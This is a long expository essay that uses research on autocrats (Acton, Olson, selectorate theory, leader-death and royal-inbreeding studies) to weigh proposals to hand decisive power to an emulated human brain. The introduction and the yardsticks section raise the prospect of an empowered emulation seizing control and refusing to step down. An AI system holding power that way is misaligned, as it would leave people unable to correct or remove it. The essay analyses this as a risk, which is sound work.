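# How rulers with near-unchecked power have used it, and what this says about trusting one person

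## The question and what would count as an answer

Some kings, emperors and dictators have ruled unchecked, meaning that no parliament, court, party or election could reliably overrule or remove them. Every such ruler so far has still needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, so the historical record covers only near-unchecked power. Economists, political scientists, historians and psychologists have studied what these rulers did with their power, usually because they wanted to explain economic growth, war or the fall of regimes.

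The same record bears on some proposals for safe advanced AI, which would give great power to a computer copy of one trusted person's brain. Nobody has built such a copy, so the nearest evidence of how it would behave is the conduct of people who have held similar power.

### Copying a person

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a brain in fine detail and then building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from ordinary simulation, which only has to get the outward results right, while an emulation also has to reproduce the inner causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model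 trained on somebody's diary. The model could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

In September 2026, Google Research announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date (*A connectomics milestone*). But Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) points out that nobody has yet uploaded a fly, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts human emulation a few decades off.

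The main reason someone might trust a copied person over an AI designed from scratch is that the person already has human values. Engineers who train an AI have to instil values and then check that the training worked, and their methods for both are imperfect. A copied person would already have a conscience and ordinary attachments, and colleagues and friends might have watched how that person behaved for forty years before the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the motives for the research, a hope that AI built like a brain would be easier to align with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, mentions a more ambitious idea, that emulations could supply a "ground-truth" for what humans value.

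An emulation might also become powerful very quickly. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece, gives two reasons. Faster hardware would let an uploaded mind think faster than any biological one. Its owner could also copy it like any other file, so one upload might become a huge population of fast thinkers. An empowered emulation is one with decisive power over the world, whether it acts directly or through other AI systems.

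The argument for trust requires the copy to work internally as the original person does, and lifelike behaviour does not show that it does. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd experiment that connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a real fly but was biologically meaningless. Even if the copy is perfect, the case for trusting it is only as good as the case for trusting the original person, and being human does not make anyone safe to trust with that much power.

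### Acton's letter

The most famous opinion on the matter comes from a quarrel about how to write history. Mandell Creighton, an English churchman, was writing a history of the papacy and edited the *English Historical Review*. Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, reviewed two volumes of the history for Creighton's journal and warned him in the covering letter that the review was "the work of an enemy", a phrase found in the appendix to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*. Creighton printed the review but complained in private, according to First Things' *Power and corruption*. Acton's answer, in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, is dated 5 April 1887.

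Acton objected that Creighton had treated the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, when the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had founded and run the Inquisition. The objection reflected a disagreement about how historians should judge people in authority. Creighton thought historians should not sneer at them from a position of moral certainty. Acton refused to judge "Pope and King unlike other men", with a presumption of innocence. He wrote that any presumption should be against the holders of power and should grow as their power grew. He went on to write, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

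People often drop the "tends to" from Acton's "power tends to corrupt"; even the summary page of Liberty Fund's *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* gives it as "power corrupts". Those two words leave room for a powerful person who stays decent. The second half of Acton's sentence, "absolute power corrupts absolutely", has no such hedge, and it is the half that concerns an unchecked ruler.

Acton's next sentence gets much less attention. "Great men are almost always bad men", he wrote, even when they have influence and no authority, and more so once authority has corrupted them as well. He is claiming both that the people who rise are worse than average to begin with and that power makes them worse. The first claim describes a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who gain power differ from people in general. Anyone who could choose the person to be empowered might avoid the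 selection effect by choosing well, but that would not prevent power from corrupting the person chosen.

Acton offered examples as evidence. He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart and that William III ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan, and he named sixteen figures, from Luther to Louis XIV, to illustrate the "general wickedness of men in authority". He did not look for counterexamples or say how many rulers he had considered. Although he had read a great many archives, his remark is a rule about where the burden of proof should lie, not a measured frequency.

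Creighton replied four days later with the beginnings of a rival theory. He conceded that he found few heroes in history, but he saw its actors as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power", and constrained by the institutions they represented. He thought that what men in power do depends on the forces behind them, which would make a pope's crimes evidence more about the papacy than about the pope.

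### Four questions

How many of the people who have held near-unchecked power used it well? This question contains four separate ones, and each needs different evidence.

Creighton's reply raises one of them, which is whether the individual matters at all. Countries prosper or suffer for many reasons outside any ruler's control, such as a drought or the price of oil. The leader effect is how much a national outcome changes because a country has one leader rather than another. If it were close to zero even where nobody can overrule the leader, the history of rulers would be useless as a guide to choosing a person. The cleanest evidence comes from natural experiments, which are events, such as an accidental death, that change the ruler for reasons unrelated to how the country is doing.

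If individual rulers do matter, does giving one person so much power do good or harm on average? Answering that requires comparing countries ruled by one person with countries where a party or council shares control, and tallying the killing, famine and war under each.

An average can hide large differences between rulers. Suppose nine unchecked rulers in ten lower growth (the yearly percentage change in national income per person) by one percentage point, and the tenth raises it by nine. The average effect is zero, but a ruler picked at random would still do harm nine times in ten. Someone who could reliably identify the tenth would do very well. So we also need to ask how often a ruler is clearly good, which means looking at rulers one at a time and separating the good from the lucky. The good ruler people usually have in mind is the benevolent autocrat, who pursues the population's welfare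 because they want to, not because their position rewards it.

Rulers may also differ from the person one would choose. Most dictators wanted power badly and beat other people who wanted it too, while the candidate for an emulation might never have sought office. The record of past rulers is a strong warning about such a candidate if power corrupted fairly ordinary people, but a weak one if most rulers were bad before they ruled. Hereditary monarchs, who got power by birth, can help distinguish these possibilities, as can psychological studies of how power affects people who have only just received it.

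### Four yardsticks

"Used it well" also needs a definition. In a set of maxims he sent to Creighton, Acton wrote that "the final judgment depends on the worst action", and he pointed out that a court hangs a murderer without asking whether he was a good husband. Hardly any ruler of a large state would pass that standard, so counting those who did would be of little use. Creighton wanted to allow for degrees of guilt. It seems better to judge rulers on several standards separately.

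Prosperity is the easiest to measure, which is one reason so much of the research uses economic growth. It is also the measure on which a ruler can most easily take credit for good luck. National income per person also does not show who received the money.

The deaths a ruler causes include people the government kills and people who starve because of its policies. Estimates for the worst episodes differ widely, and historians disagree about the extent to which rulers intended famines or could have foreseen them.

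The wars a ruler starts should be measured separately because many of the victims are foreigners, who don't appear in the ruler's national statistics. Acton would have counted these deaths with the other deaths a ruler causes: "Murder may be done by legal means, by plausible and profitable war". Deciding who started a war is difficult because both sides usually have their own account of it.

The most important measure for an empowered emulation is how ready it is to accept limits or step down, because if it governed badly and refused to leave, there might be nobody left who could remove it.

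Rulers can pass on one of these and fail on another. Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in a coup in 1973, lost a plebiscite in 1988 and handed over to an elected president in 1990. That counts as leaving, though grudgingly, since the other commanders in the junta would not help him set the result aside. He clearly fails on deaths, because his government killed some 3,000 people or made them disappear. Francisco Franco fails on both deaths and leaving, since he had tens of thousands of people executed after the civil war and kept power until he died in 1975. His result on prosperity depends on the years one picks, because Spain's economy grew very fast in the 1960s after two poor decades under him.

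### Finding the rulers and rating their limits

Counting rulers requires a list of who actually ruled, which can take some research to establish. The standard list is Archigos, which Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza present in *Introducing Archigos*. Their version covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page offers one that runs to the end of 2015. They list the person who actually exercised power, whatever their title. For example, they include Rafael Trujillo for the years between 1938 and 1942, when he kept running the Dominican Republic without formally being president. For communist states, they generally list the head of the party.

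The 2009 article describes 3,025 spells in office. Half lasted less than two years, and about one in twenty lasted more than sixteen, so counting rulers can give quite different results from counting the years people lived under them. About 18 per cent of the spells began irregularly, for example with a coup, and those leaders were over three times as likely as other leaders to lose office irregularly.

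Goemans and colleagues also tracked what happened to leaders in the year after they lost power, and their figures make readiness to leave office harder to use as a test of a ruler. Of the leaders who left office by regular means, 93 per cent went unpunished, compared with 19 per cent of those who lost it irregularly. The rest of the second group went into exile or prison, or died. A dictator who clings to office may therefore be greedy for power, or may reasonably fear what would follow its loss. An emulation that nobody could punish would not have that fear, though whether security makes rulers behave better in general is a separate dispute.

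Archigos gives rulers' names and dates, but researchers have mostly used Polity to measure the limits on them. Polity rates political regimes from -10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic) by subtracting an autocracy rating out of ten from a democracy rating out of ten. Both ratings draw on how a country picks its chief executive, what limits that executive faces and how freely people can compete in politics. Polity also rates the limits separately on a scale from 1 to 7, which WeSISpedia's *Executive Constraints Concept. Polity IV* describes. The scale runs from "Unlimited Authority" at 1, where the executive faces no regular limits, to 7, where a legislature or ruling party is at least the executive's equal. For a 1, coders look for signs such as a constitution that the executive ignores, an assembly that meets only at the executive's pleasure, or repeated rule by decree. The threat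 of a coup or an assassination does not count as a regular limit, so a 1 is close to what "near-unchecked" means.

Polity has weaknesses for this purpose. Limits on the executive account for at most three of the ten autocracy points, so rulers of two countries with the same overall score can have quite different freedom of action. Coders also find these limits hard to judge. When the project's new coders rescored 148 countries for 1999, 88 per cent of the scores came within two points of the old ones, and disagreements were most often about this component. Polity also rates regimes rather than individual rulers, and Cuba's score moved only from -9 to -7 when Castro replaced Batista. The "executive" may even be a group, so a country with a low rating may not have one person in charge. Political scientists who care about that also distinguish between two kinds of autocrat, the leader of a state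 that is not a democracy. Under personalist rule, power lies with one person or a very small circle, while in an institutionalised autocracy a party, legislature or military body limits the leader.

The other main source is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). Its researchers ask country experts, typically five or more for each item, to rate things like media censorship and whether the legislature investigates the executive. They combine the answers into indices from 0 to 1, with a stated margin of uncertainty. The University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) reports that V-Dem draws on around 4,200 scholars and other experts and covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 onwards. V-Dem also sorts countries into four types: liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies (which hold elections without being democracies)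 and closed autocracies.

V-Dem is more current than Polity. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, lost its US government funding in 2020, and its public data stop at 2018. It still posts notes on the United States, which show how far careful raters can differ. From 20 January 2025, the centre rates the American executive 1, meaning unlimited authority, and gives the country an overall score of 0. V-Dem also records a steep fall for 2025, from 0.75 to 0.57 on its index of liberal democracy, but still ranks the United States 51st of 179 countries.

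## Theory: why a selfish ruler may govern well and a kind one badly

A researcher with a list of rulers and ratings of how limited their power was can pick out the countries that prospered under one person. Theories of dictatorship give reasons not to conclude from this prosperity that those rulers were good people. Economists and political scientists have mostly assumed that rulers are selfish and asked when a selfish ruler would still keep order, build roads and leave people's property alone. Their answers depend on the ruler's circumstances, and in some circumstances even a well-meaning ruler would govern badly.

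### Bandits who settle down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the American economist Mancur Olson, starts from a remark by a monarchist in a poor Italian village, who thought a king would look after his country the way a homeowner fixes bad wiring. Olson disliked the conclusion but could not fault the argument about incentives. He found an explanation while reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also fought off travelling bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

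A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would get whatever he left, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit who has driven out other thieves does better by taking only part of what people produce each year, since they will work and save more if they can keep the rest. He also gains from preventing murder, because the people killed would have paid him tax.

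Olson calls this kind of stake in a country's output an "encompassing interest". Its size determines how much a selfish ruler spends on public goods, which benefit everyone, such as courts or roads. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income keeps spending until the last dollar adds only three dollars to that income, because one of the three comes back as tax. The population as a whole would gain from further spending.

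McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, also considered a ruling group that earns a living in the private economy. A simple example shows why that matters. Suppose a country's output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate, so people produce 100 if nobody taxes them and nothing if the ruler takes it all. The ruler keeps all the tax, and also receives a share s of the income left after tax, perhaps from royal estates or family firms. The ruler's total income is

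100(1 − t)[t + s(1 − t)].

A ruler who wants as much income as possible sets the tax rate at (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s), or at zero if s is one half or more.

| Ruler's share (s) | Tax rate chosen | Output | Ruler's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | about 67 | about 33 | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The ruler is equally selfish in every row. Output doubles between the first row and the third because a ruler who receives half of private income would lose more of that income by taxing than the tax would raise. A selfless ruler would also choose a tax rate of zero here, so nobody could use the tax rate or output to tell which ruler was selfish. In the last row, the country produces as much as it can, but everyone except the ruler is worse off than under the ruler who taxed half their income, so output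 is an incomplete measure of good government.

This makes benevolence hard to identify from economic results. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, use a definition on which the benevolent autocrat aims for the highest possible national output. A selfish ruler with half the economy has the same aim. Rizio and Skali add that the benevolent autocrat's decisions are not self-serving, but this can't be judged from growth figures. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, finds that a wholly selfish dictator may even invest more in things like transport and education than a wholly benevolent one. The selfish dictator's heavy taxes shrink the income he can tax, and the extra investment recovers some of it.

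A stationary bandit has reason to spare his subjects' property only if he expects to stay. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years will leave it with its owner, while one who expects to last a year will seize it. Olson therefore thought that subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that a king who cared about his heirs would look even further ahead. But even if a long-term ruler promises never to seize the workshop, no judge can enforce the promise, so the owner may still be afraid to invest. Olson also thought that fast growth under a capable dictator would last for only one or two rulers.

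Actual dictators often fit the model badly. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson had partly anticipated this objection, since he thought autocrats did most of their damage by pursuing military power, prestige and territory, which cost far more than palaces. But if a ruler wants those things more than income, there is much less reason under the model to expect the population to benefit.

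Mobutu Sese Seko is an awkward case for a different reason, because he plainly wanted money. He ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. Rizio and Skali report that income per person fell by at least half in that time, while Mobutu amassed about $5 billion. Perhaps he always expected to lose power soon and so never planned for the long term. It may matter more that he could stay in power without the country prospering.

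### Paying the people who keep a ruler in place

McGuire assumes a king who keeps power forever at no cost. Real rulers have to keep their supporters, and selectorate theory is about what that costs. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out the theory's mathematics in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and expanded it into a book in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the smaller group within it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

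*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of selectorates and winning coalitions. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole electorate, because almost any citizen had some tiny chance of rising to political prominence. Saddam Hussein's winning coalition in Iraq consisted of the Republican Guard and his clan, even though every adult could vote.

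Suppose a ruler has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If the ruler needs ten supporters, each can get $100 in cash, which they prefer to the public good. If the ruler needs a hundred, each would get only $10, so they would rather have the public good. The ruler should switch at fifty supporters, when each share is worth $20. The size of the population doesn't affect this choice. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but a ruler who needs ten supporters would still do better to pay the ten.

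The size of the selectorate affects how much a ruler has to pay supporters. Supporters who join a plot cannot be sure that the new ruler will keep them on. If a ruler needs W people out of a selectorate of S, each person's chance of a place in the next coalition is W/S. That chance is one half if ten generals are chosen from twenty officers, and one in a thousand if ten officials are chosen from a party of ten thousand. The officials will therefore stay loyal for much less than the generals, and the ruler can keep the difference.

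The theory assumes only that rulers want to stay in office, not that they are greedy, and a kind ruler also needs office to do any good. But if ten generals keep that ruler in power and the whole $1,000 goes on clinics, a rival can win the generals over with cash. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore predict that autocrats who favour public goods will tend to lose power sooner than corrupt ones. They call civic-mindedness "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful policy. One of their examples of a tiny coalition is the armed force that sustained Leopold II of Belgium in the Congo. If their prediction is right, long-serving autocrats are a biased sample, because some of the kinder ones will have fallen early.

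The statistical evidence for the theory is less persuasive than its logic. The 2003 book attributed most of the effects of democracy to the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the book's statistical method suffers from omitted variable bias, meaning that the effects of factors it leaves out can be mistaken for effects of coalition size. Coalition size is also hard to measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gave Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew 0.75 for coalition size but only 0.40 for democracy. They said the higher score might overstate how broadly based his government was, or might reflect popular support that the democracy score missed. Lee's success fits the theory much better if the second explanation is right.

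### Insiders who can dismiss a failing ruler

Some autocracies with small ruling groups have done very well. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu 2007) explains their success by what insiders risk when they remove a bad ruler. In the model, a ruler belongs to one of two groups, and nobody else can observe whether the ruler is good or bad. A good ruler always chooses the policy that benefits everyone, while a bad one can gain privately by choosing the wrong policy. Insiders from the ruler's own group can dismiss the ruler, but the other group may win the contest for power that follows.

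Suppose the insiders have privileges worth 50 that they would lose if the other group won. A good replacement would be worth 40 to them, and one candidate in four is good, so a change of ruler would gain them 10 on average. They will dismiss a bad ruler only if the risk of losing power is below one in five. A bad ruler who knows that the insiders can safely act has a reason to govern well, at least until someone offers a large enough bribe. That reason disappears if the insiders are afraid to act. It also weakens once they know what sort of ruler they have, since bad dictators imitate good ones only while there is enough doubt about which they are (Gilli and Li 2021).

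Besley and Kudamatsu looked for signs of this in the historical record. They called an autocracy economically successful if its growth rate was in the top fifth of all regimes, including democracies, that had lasted at least five years. The yearly chance of a change of leader was 13 per cent in successful autocracies and 7 per cent in the others. This fits the theory, but they do not claim that turnover caused the growth. They found no such link for health or schooling.

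The histories of Guinea and Romania are also suggestive. Guinea's economy shrank under Ahmed Sékou Touré, who ruled from independence in 1958 until his death in 1984. About a week after he died, soldiers seized power and dissolved his party, so its leaders had probably been right to think their power depended on him. In Romania, senior communists chose Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1965, and for some years the country did well on growth, health and education. By the late 1970s he had built a personality cult and nobody in the party could restrain him. His economic policies in the 1980s were ruinous.

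China after Mao is the best-known case that fits. The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, gradually moved power away from Hua Guofeng, apparently because its members disliked his attempt to continue Mao's policies. It later forced out Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, partly over the economy but also because it considered them too sympathetic to student protesters. So insiders who can dismiss a ruler may have their own definition of failure.

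The economic successes of Spain under Franco and South Korea under Park Chung Hee do not fit the theory. Besley and Kudamatsu found little sign that anyone inside either regime could credibly threaten to remove its ruler. In 1957 Franco appointed two technocrats as economic ministers, and he then accepted their plan to abandon economic self-sufficiency, although it went against his ideology. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that strikes and student protests may have pushed him into it, or that he may have been a good ruler in the model's sense. In the model, a good ruler is one who would not trade a sound policy for private gain, so Franco could qualify even though he had tens of thousands of people executed.

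The theory explains why institutionalised autocracies might do well, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an unchecked ruler, whom insiders by definition cannot reliably remove. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) finds that average growth is lower under personalist rule, at 1.37 per cent a year against 2.31 per cent.

### How good intentions go wrong

A ruler who wants to help people has to know how they are doing. In the "dictator's dilemma", described by the economist Ronald Wintrobe and summarised by Blattman and colleagues, subordinates who fear reprisals withhold bad news that the ruler needs in order to survive. The power to punish anyone therefore makes it harder for the ruler to find out what is going on. A kind ruler might never punish an honest official, but the official cannot be certain of that and has a career to protect. Blattman and colleagues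 think the problem is worse when one person or a small group makes the decisions. A ruler might, for example, invade a neighbour without understanding how hard it will resist.

Able advisers could help a ruler govern well, but they are also a threat to the ruler. In a model by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, cited by Blattman and colleagues, competent aides are better at judging which plots would succeed, and so better at choosing when to betray the ruler. Weak rulers therefore give up competence to get loyalty. A benevolent ruler who believes that any successor would be worse for the country has a public-spirited reason to do the same, but the public still gets less competent ministers.

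Even a well-informed ruler with excellent ministers will sometimes be wrong. In 1991 the economist Raaj Sah argued that concentrating decisions in fewer hands makes a country's results more variable. Suppose anyone deciding on a new farming policy has a 70 per cent chance of getting it right. If one ruler decides for ten provinces, there is a 30 per cent chance that all ten get the wrong policy. If each province decides independently, the average result is the same, but the chance that all ten get it wrong is about six in a million. The chance that all ten get it right also falls, from 70 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

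Growth rates show this sort of spread. Besley and Kudamatsu found that autocracies had more very good and more very bad growth records than democracies, and the results for health and education also varied more. Other things could produce the same pattern, such as dependence on one export. But if Sah's argument explains even part of it, some of history's most successful autocrats were no wiser or kinder than the failures, and succeeded because they made large, risky decisions for the whole country that happened to turn out well.

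### What would count as evidence of benevolence

How much a good result reveals about a ruler depends on how likely a selfish ruler was to achieve it too. Let p be the share of rulers who mean well, g the chance that a country does well under one of them, and b the chance that it does well under a selfish ruler. The probability that a successful ruler meant well is then

pg / (pg + (1 − p)b).

Besley and Kudamatsu's insiders reason in this way about their ruler, in the simpler case where a good ruler never fails.

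Suppose one ruler in ten means well. If a large stake in the economy or a watchful party gives every ruler a reason to govern well, well-meaning and selfish rulers might both succeed eight times in ten. The probability that a successful ruler meant well is then still one in ten, so success is no evidence of character. Now suppose that nothing rewards good government. Selfish rulers succeed only by luck, say one time in ten, and well-meaning rulers succeed six times in ten, because frightened officials and bad bets still cause some of them to fail. The probability that a successful ruler meant well then rises to four in ten.

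An empowered emulation might well have nobody able to reward or punish it. To credit a past ruler with benevolence, one would therefore look for someone who governed well despite owning little of the economy, when supporters would have been content with favours and no insider could have forced a change of policy. The evidence would be stronger still if the ruler had lost money or power by governing well.

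## Natural experiments: sudden deaths and accidents of birth

Searching the record for benevolent rulers is worthwhile only if it matters who rules, and Creighton thought it mattered less than Acton did. Comparing a country's growth under one leader with its growth under the next is an unreliable test, because growth also affects who is in power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) cites earlier research showing that American voters are more likely to re-elect an incumbent in a boom, and that coups are rarer when growth is high.

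Suppose a country grows by 3 per cent a year whoever rules it. A drought then shrinks the economy by 5 per cent, officers overthrow the president, and the rains return. Growth averaged 1.4 per cent over the president's last five years and 3 per cent over his successor's first five. Neither leader affected growth, but the comparison makes the successor look better. The timing of a fatal heart attack doesn't depend on drought, so comparing growth before and after a leader's sudden death is fairer.

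### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken identified the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and found 105 who had died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy may give people a reason to kill a president. Of the other 77, illness killed 65 and accidents killed 12. Heart disease was the most common cause. Among the accidents, several leaders died in plane crashes, an Australian prime minister drowned while skin-diving, and a Sri Lankan prime minister was thrown from a horse. Jones and Olken had usable growth figures for 57 of the 77 deaths.

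For each one, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before the death with the five years after. They left out the year of the death to avoid counting any brief turmoil. Some of the differences are large. Growth in China averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and faced a guerrilla insurgency. It grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

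Cases like these prove little on their own because growth varies a lot from year to year even without a change of ruler. In the countries studied, yearly growth had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 6 percentage points. Averaging over five years reduces this variation, but the difference between two five-year averages would still have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points by chance alone.

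Jones and Olken therefore asked whether growth changed more around the deaths than luck would explain. They squared the change in growth at each death, divided it by the squared change one would expect from that country's ordinary ups and downs, and averaged the results. They call this average J. If leaders make no difference, J should be close to 1. If they do, and each new leader is unrelated in quality to the last, then

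J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²,

where T is the number of years in each average, σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, and θ is the leader effect, meaning the change in growth that comes from one standard deviation of leader quality. J came out at 1.312. With T at 5 and σ at 6 points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year.

That is a large effect. If leader quality follows a bell curve, a leader one standard deviation above average is better than about five in six leaders. Ten years under that leader would leave a country about 16 per cent richer than ten years under an average one. The true figure could be higher, because rulers often resemble their predecessors, and replacing a ruler with a similar one would change little even if rulers mattered a lot.

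The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a J this high about 6 per cent of the time. Jones and Olken also ran a test that makes fewer assumptions. They ranked the change in growth at each death among the changes at other dates in the same country. The deaths fell near the top or bottom more often than expected, a result that chance would produce about 2 per cent of the time. Both results became stronger when they dropped the ten leaders who had been in office for less than two years. When they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect vanished, as it should. Recent growth did not predict the deaths.

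The effect came from autocracies. Jones and Olken counted a leader as an autocrat if the country's Polity score was 0 or below in the year before the death, which gave them 29 autocrats and 22 democrats. J was 1.62 for the autocrats, which implies a leader effect of 2.1 points a year, and 1.00 for the democrats, the value expected if it made no difference who led the country.

Among the autocrats, they found a strong effect in regimes without political parties and none in regimes with them. The effect was also much stronger where there was no legislature. We would expect this if parties and legislatures limit rulers, but the groups are tiny, with nine autocrats in the first and fifteen in the second. They found no leader effect in the poorest countries, and suggest that rulers of very weak states may not be able to change much.

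### Whether growth rose or fell

These results don't mean that autocrats are bad for growth, because squaring the changes in growth removes their direction. A four-point rise after a death counts the same as a four-point fall. In drafts from 2003 and 2004, Jones and Olken said that growth tended to rise after an autocrat died. In the 2005 version, growth rises by an average of 0.4 points after the death of an autocrat and falls by an average of 0.5 points after the death of a democrat, but the difference is not statistically significant. Across all the deaths, the average change is almost exactly zero.

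Even a firm finding of zero effect would not show that autocrats do no harm, because the successor is often another autocrat, as when François Duvalier of Haiti died in 1971 and his son took over. Suppose that every autocrat lowers growth, some by one percentage point and others by seven. Growth would change sharply at many deaths and J would be well above 1, although no ruler had done any good. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones 2008) leaves open whether leaders can be good for growth, bad for it, or both.

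The deaths allow a rough check on Acton. If power corrupts rulers and corrupt rulers damage the economy, a country should gain more from the death of a ruler after thirty years in power than after three. Jones and Olken, who quote Acton's sentence, looked for this pattern. Neither the length of a leader's rule nor the leader's age predicted how growth would change, even when they accounted for whether the leader was an autocrat. This is some evidence against the idea that rulers get steadily worse, but it is a weak test of Acton's claim, since a ruler can become much crueller without the economy shrinking.

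Jones and Olken also found that inflation shifted noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, perhaps because such rulers often control the central bank. The evidence on government spending and trade was mixed or weak, and they found no unusual change in wars or civil conflicts. But wars are rare, so a few dozen rulers' deaths might not reveal an effect even if rulers cause many of the wars that occur.

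We also can't learn much about a single ruler from a single death. On these estimates, the typical gap in quality between an autocrat and the next one is worth about 3 percentage points of annual growth, smaller than the 3.8 points that luck produces. This makes it very hard to say which particular autocrats were good.

### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken excluded assassinations from their first study but used them in a second, *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Assassins do not choose their targets or timing at random, but luck often determines whether they succeed. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 15 minutes before a bomb went off there. Jones and Olken compared leaders who died in an attack with leaders who survived one, counting only attempts in which someone discharged a weapon.

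According to Jones's summary of the results, killing an autocrat tripled the usual rate of transitions to democracy, while killing a democratic leader did not change the country's institutions. So some autocracies apparently last because a particular person is alive to keep them going.

This evidence bears on how willing rulers are to accept limits, which growth figures do not measure. It suggests that at least some of the autocrats were blocking a move to democracy that would otherwise have happened. But some rulers are likelier targets for assassination than others, and the death of a secure or popular autocrat might not have the same effect. A ruler who survives an attempt may also respond with a crackdown, which would widen the gap between countries where the ruler died and countries where he survived, even if the dead rulers had not been blocking democracy.

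### A lottery of royal births

The study of sudden deaths leaves two gaps, which Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) try to fill in *History's Masters*. Jones and Olken observed how fast the economy grew, but not how good the leader was. And although the date of a death is random, the choice of the next leader is not. Hereditary monarchy helps with the second problem because the crown usually passed to the next in line, regardless of ability.

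Ottinger and Voigtländer took their measure of ability from Frederick Adams Woods, an American who lectured in biology at MIT. In a 1913 book, Woods graded the rulers of 13 European states, from the tenth century to the end of the eighteenth, giving each a plus, a minus or something in between for intellect. He graded the state's condition during each reign the same way, considering factors such as its finances, army, trade, and law and order. Both grades are available for 339 reigns. He rated 123 of the rulers clearly capable and 128 clearly incapable.

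On average, a ruler one standard deviation more capable had a state that performed 0.62 standard deviations better. Woods concluded that nations had very rarely progressed except under a strong sovereign. But he had graded both the rulers and the states from histories written by people who knew how each reign had turned out, so a king might have seemed clever only because his armies won.

Ottinger and Voigtländer partly addressed this by adding outcomes that did not depend on Woods's opinion. They used maps of Europe's borders at five-year intervals to calculate how much land each ruler gained or lost, and estimated how many people lived in the state's cities at the start and end of each reign. They also needed what economists call an instrument, something that affected a ruler's ability but that the state of the country could not have caused, and they chose inbreeding.

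Everyone has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Many genetic faults do harm only when both copies have them. This is more likely if the parents are related, since both may have inherited the same fault from a shared ancestor. The coefficient of inbreeding is the percentage chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of a brother and sister.

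Europe's royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing the risks. Carlos II of Spain, who became king in 1665, had an inbreeding coefficient of just over 25 percent. His parents were uncle and niece, and earlier marriages between relatives had raised the figure further. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Woods called him an "imbecile". Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 percent. Woods thought him efficient and well balanced, and Spain did well under him.

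Two kings could easily be a coincidence, so Ottinger and Voigtländer compared rulers of the same state across the 238 reigns for which they had family trees. Each standard deviation of additional inbreeding was associated with a drop of 0.31 standard deviations in the ruler's ability and 0.25 in the state's performance. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, then one standard deviation more ability improved the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations (0.25 divided by 0.31). They made the same comparison for land and cities.

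| Outcome over a reign | One standard deviation more inbreeding | One standard deviation more ability, estimated from inbreeding |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's grade for the state | −0.25 standard deviations | +0.8 standard deviations |
| Land area | −5% | +16% |
| Urban population | −4% | +14% |

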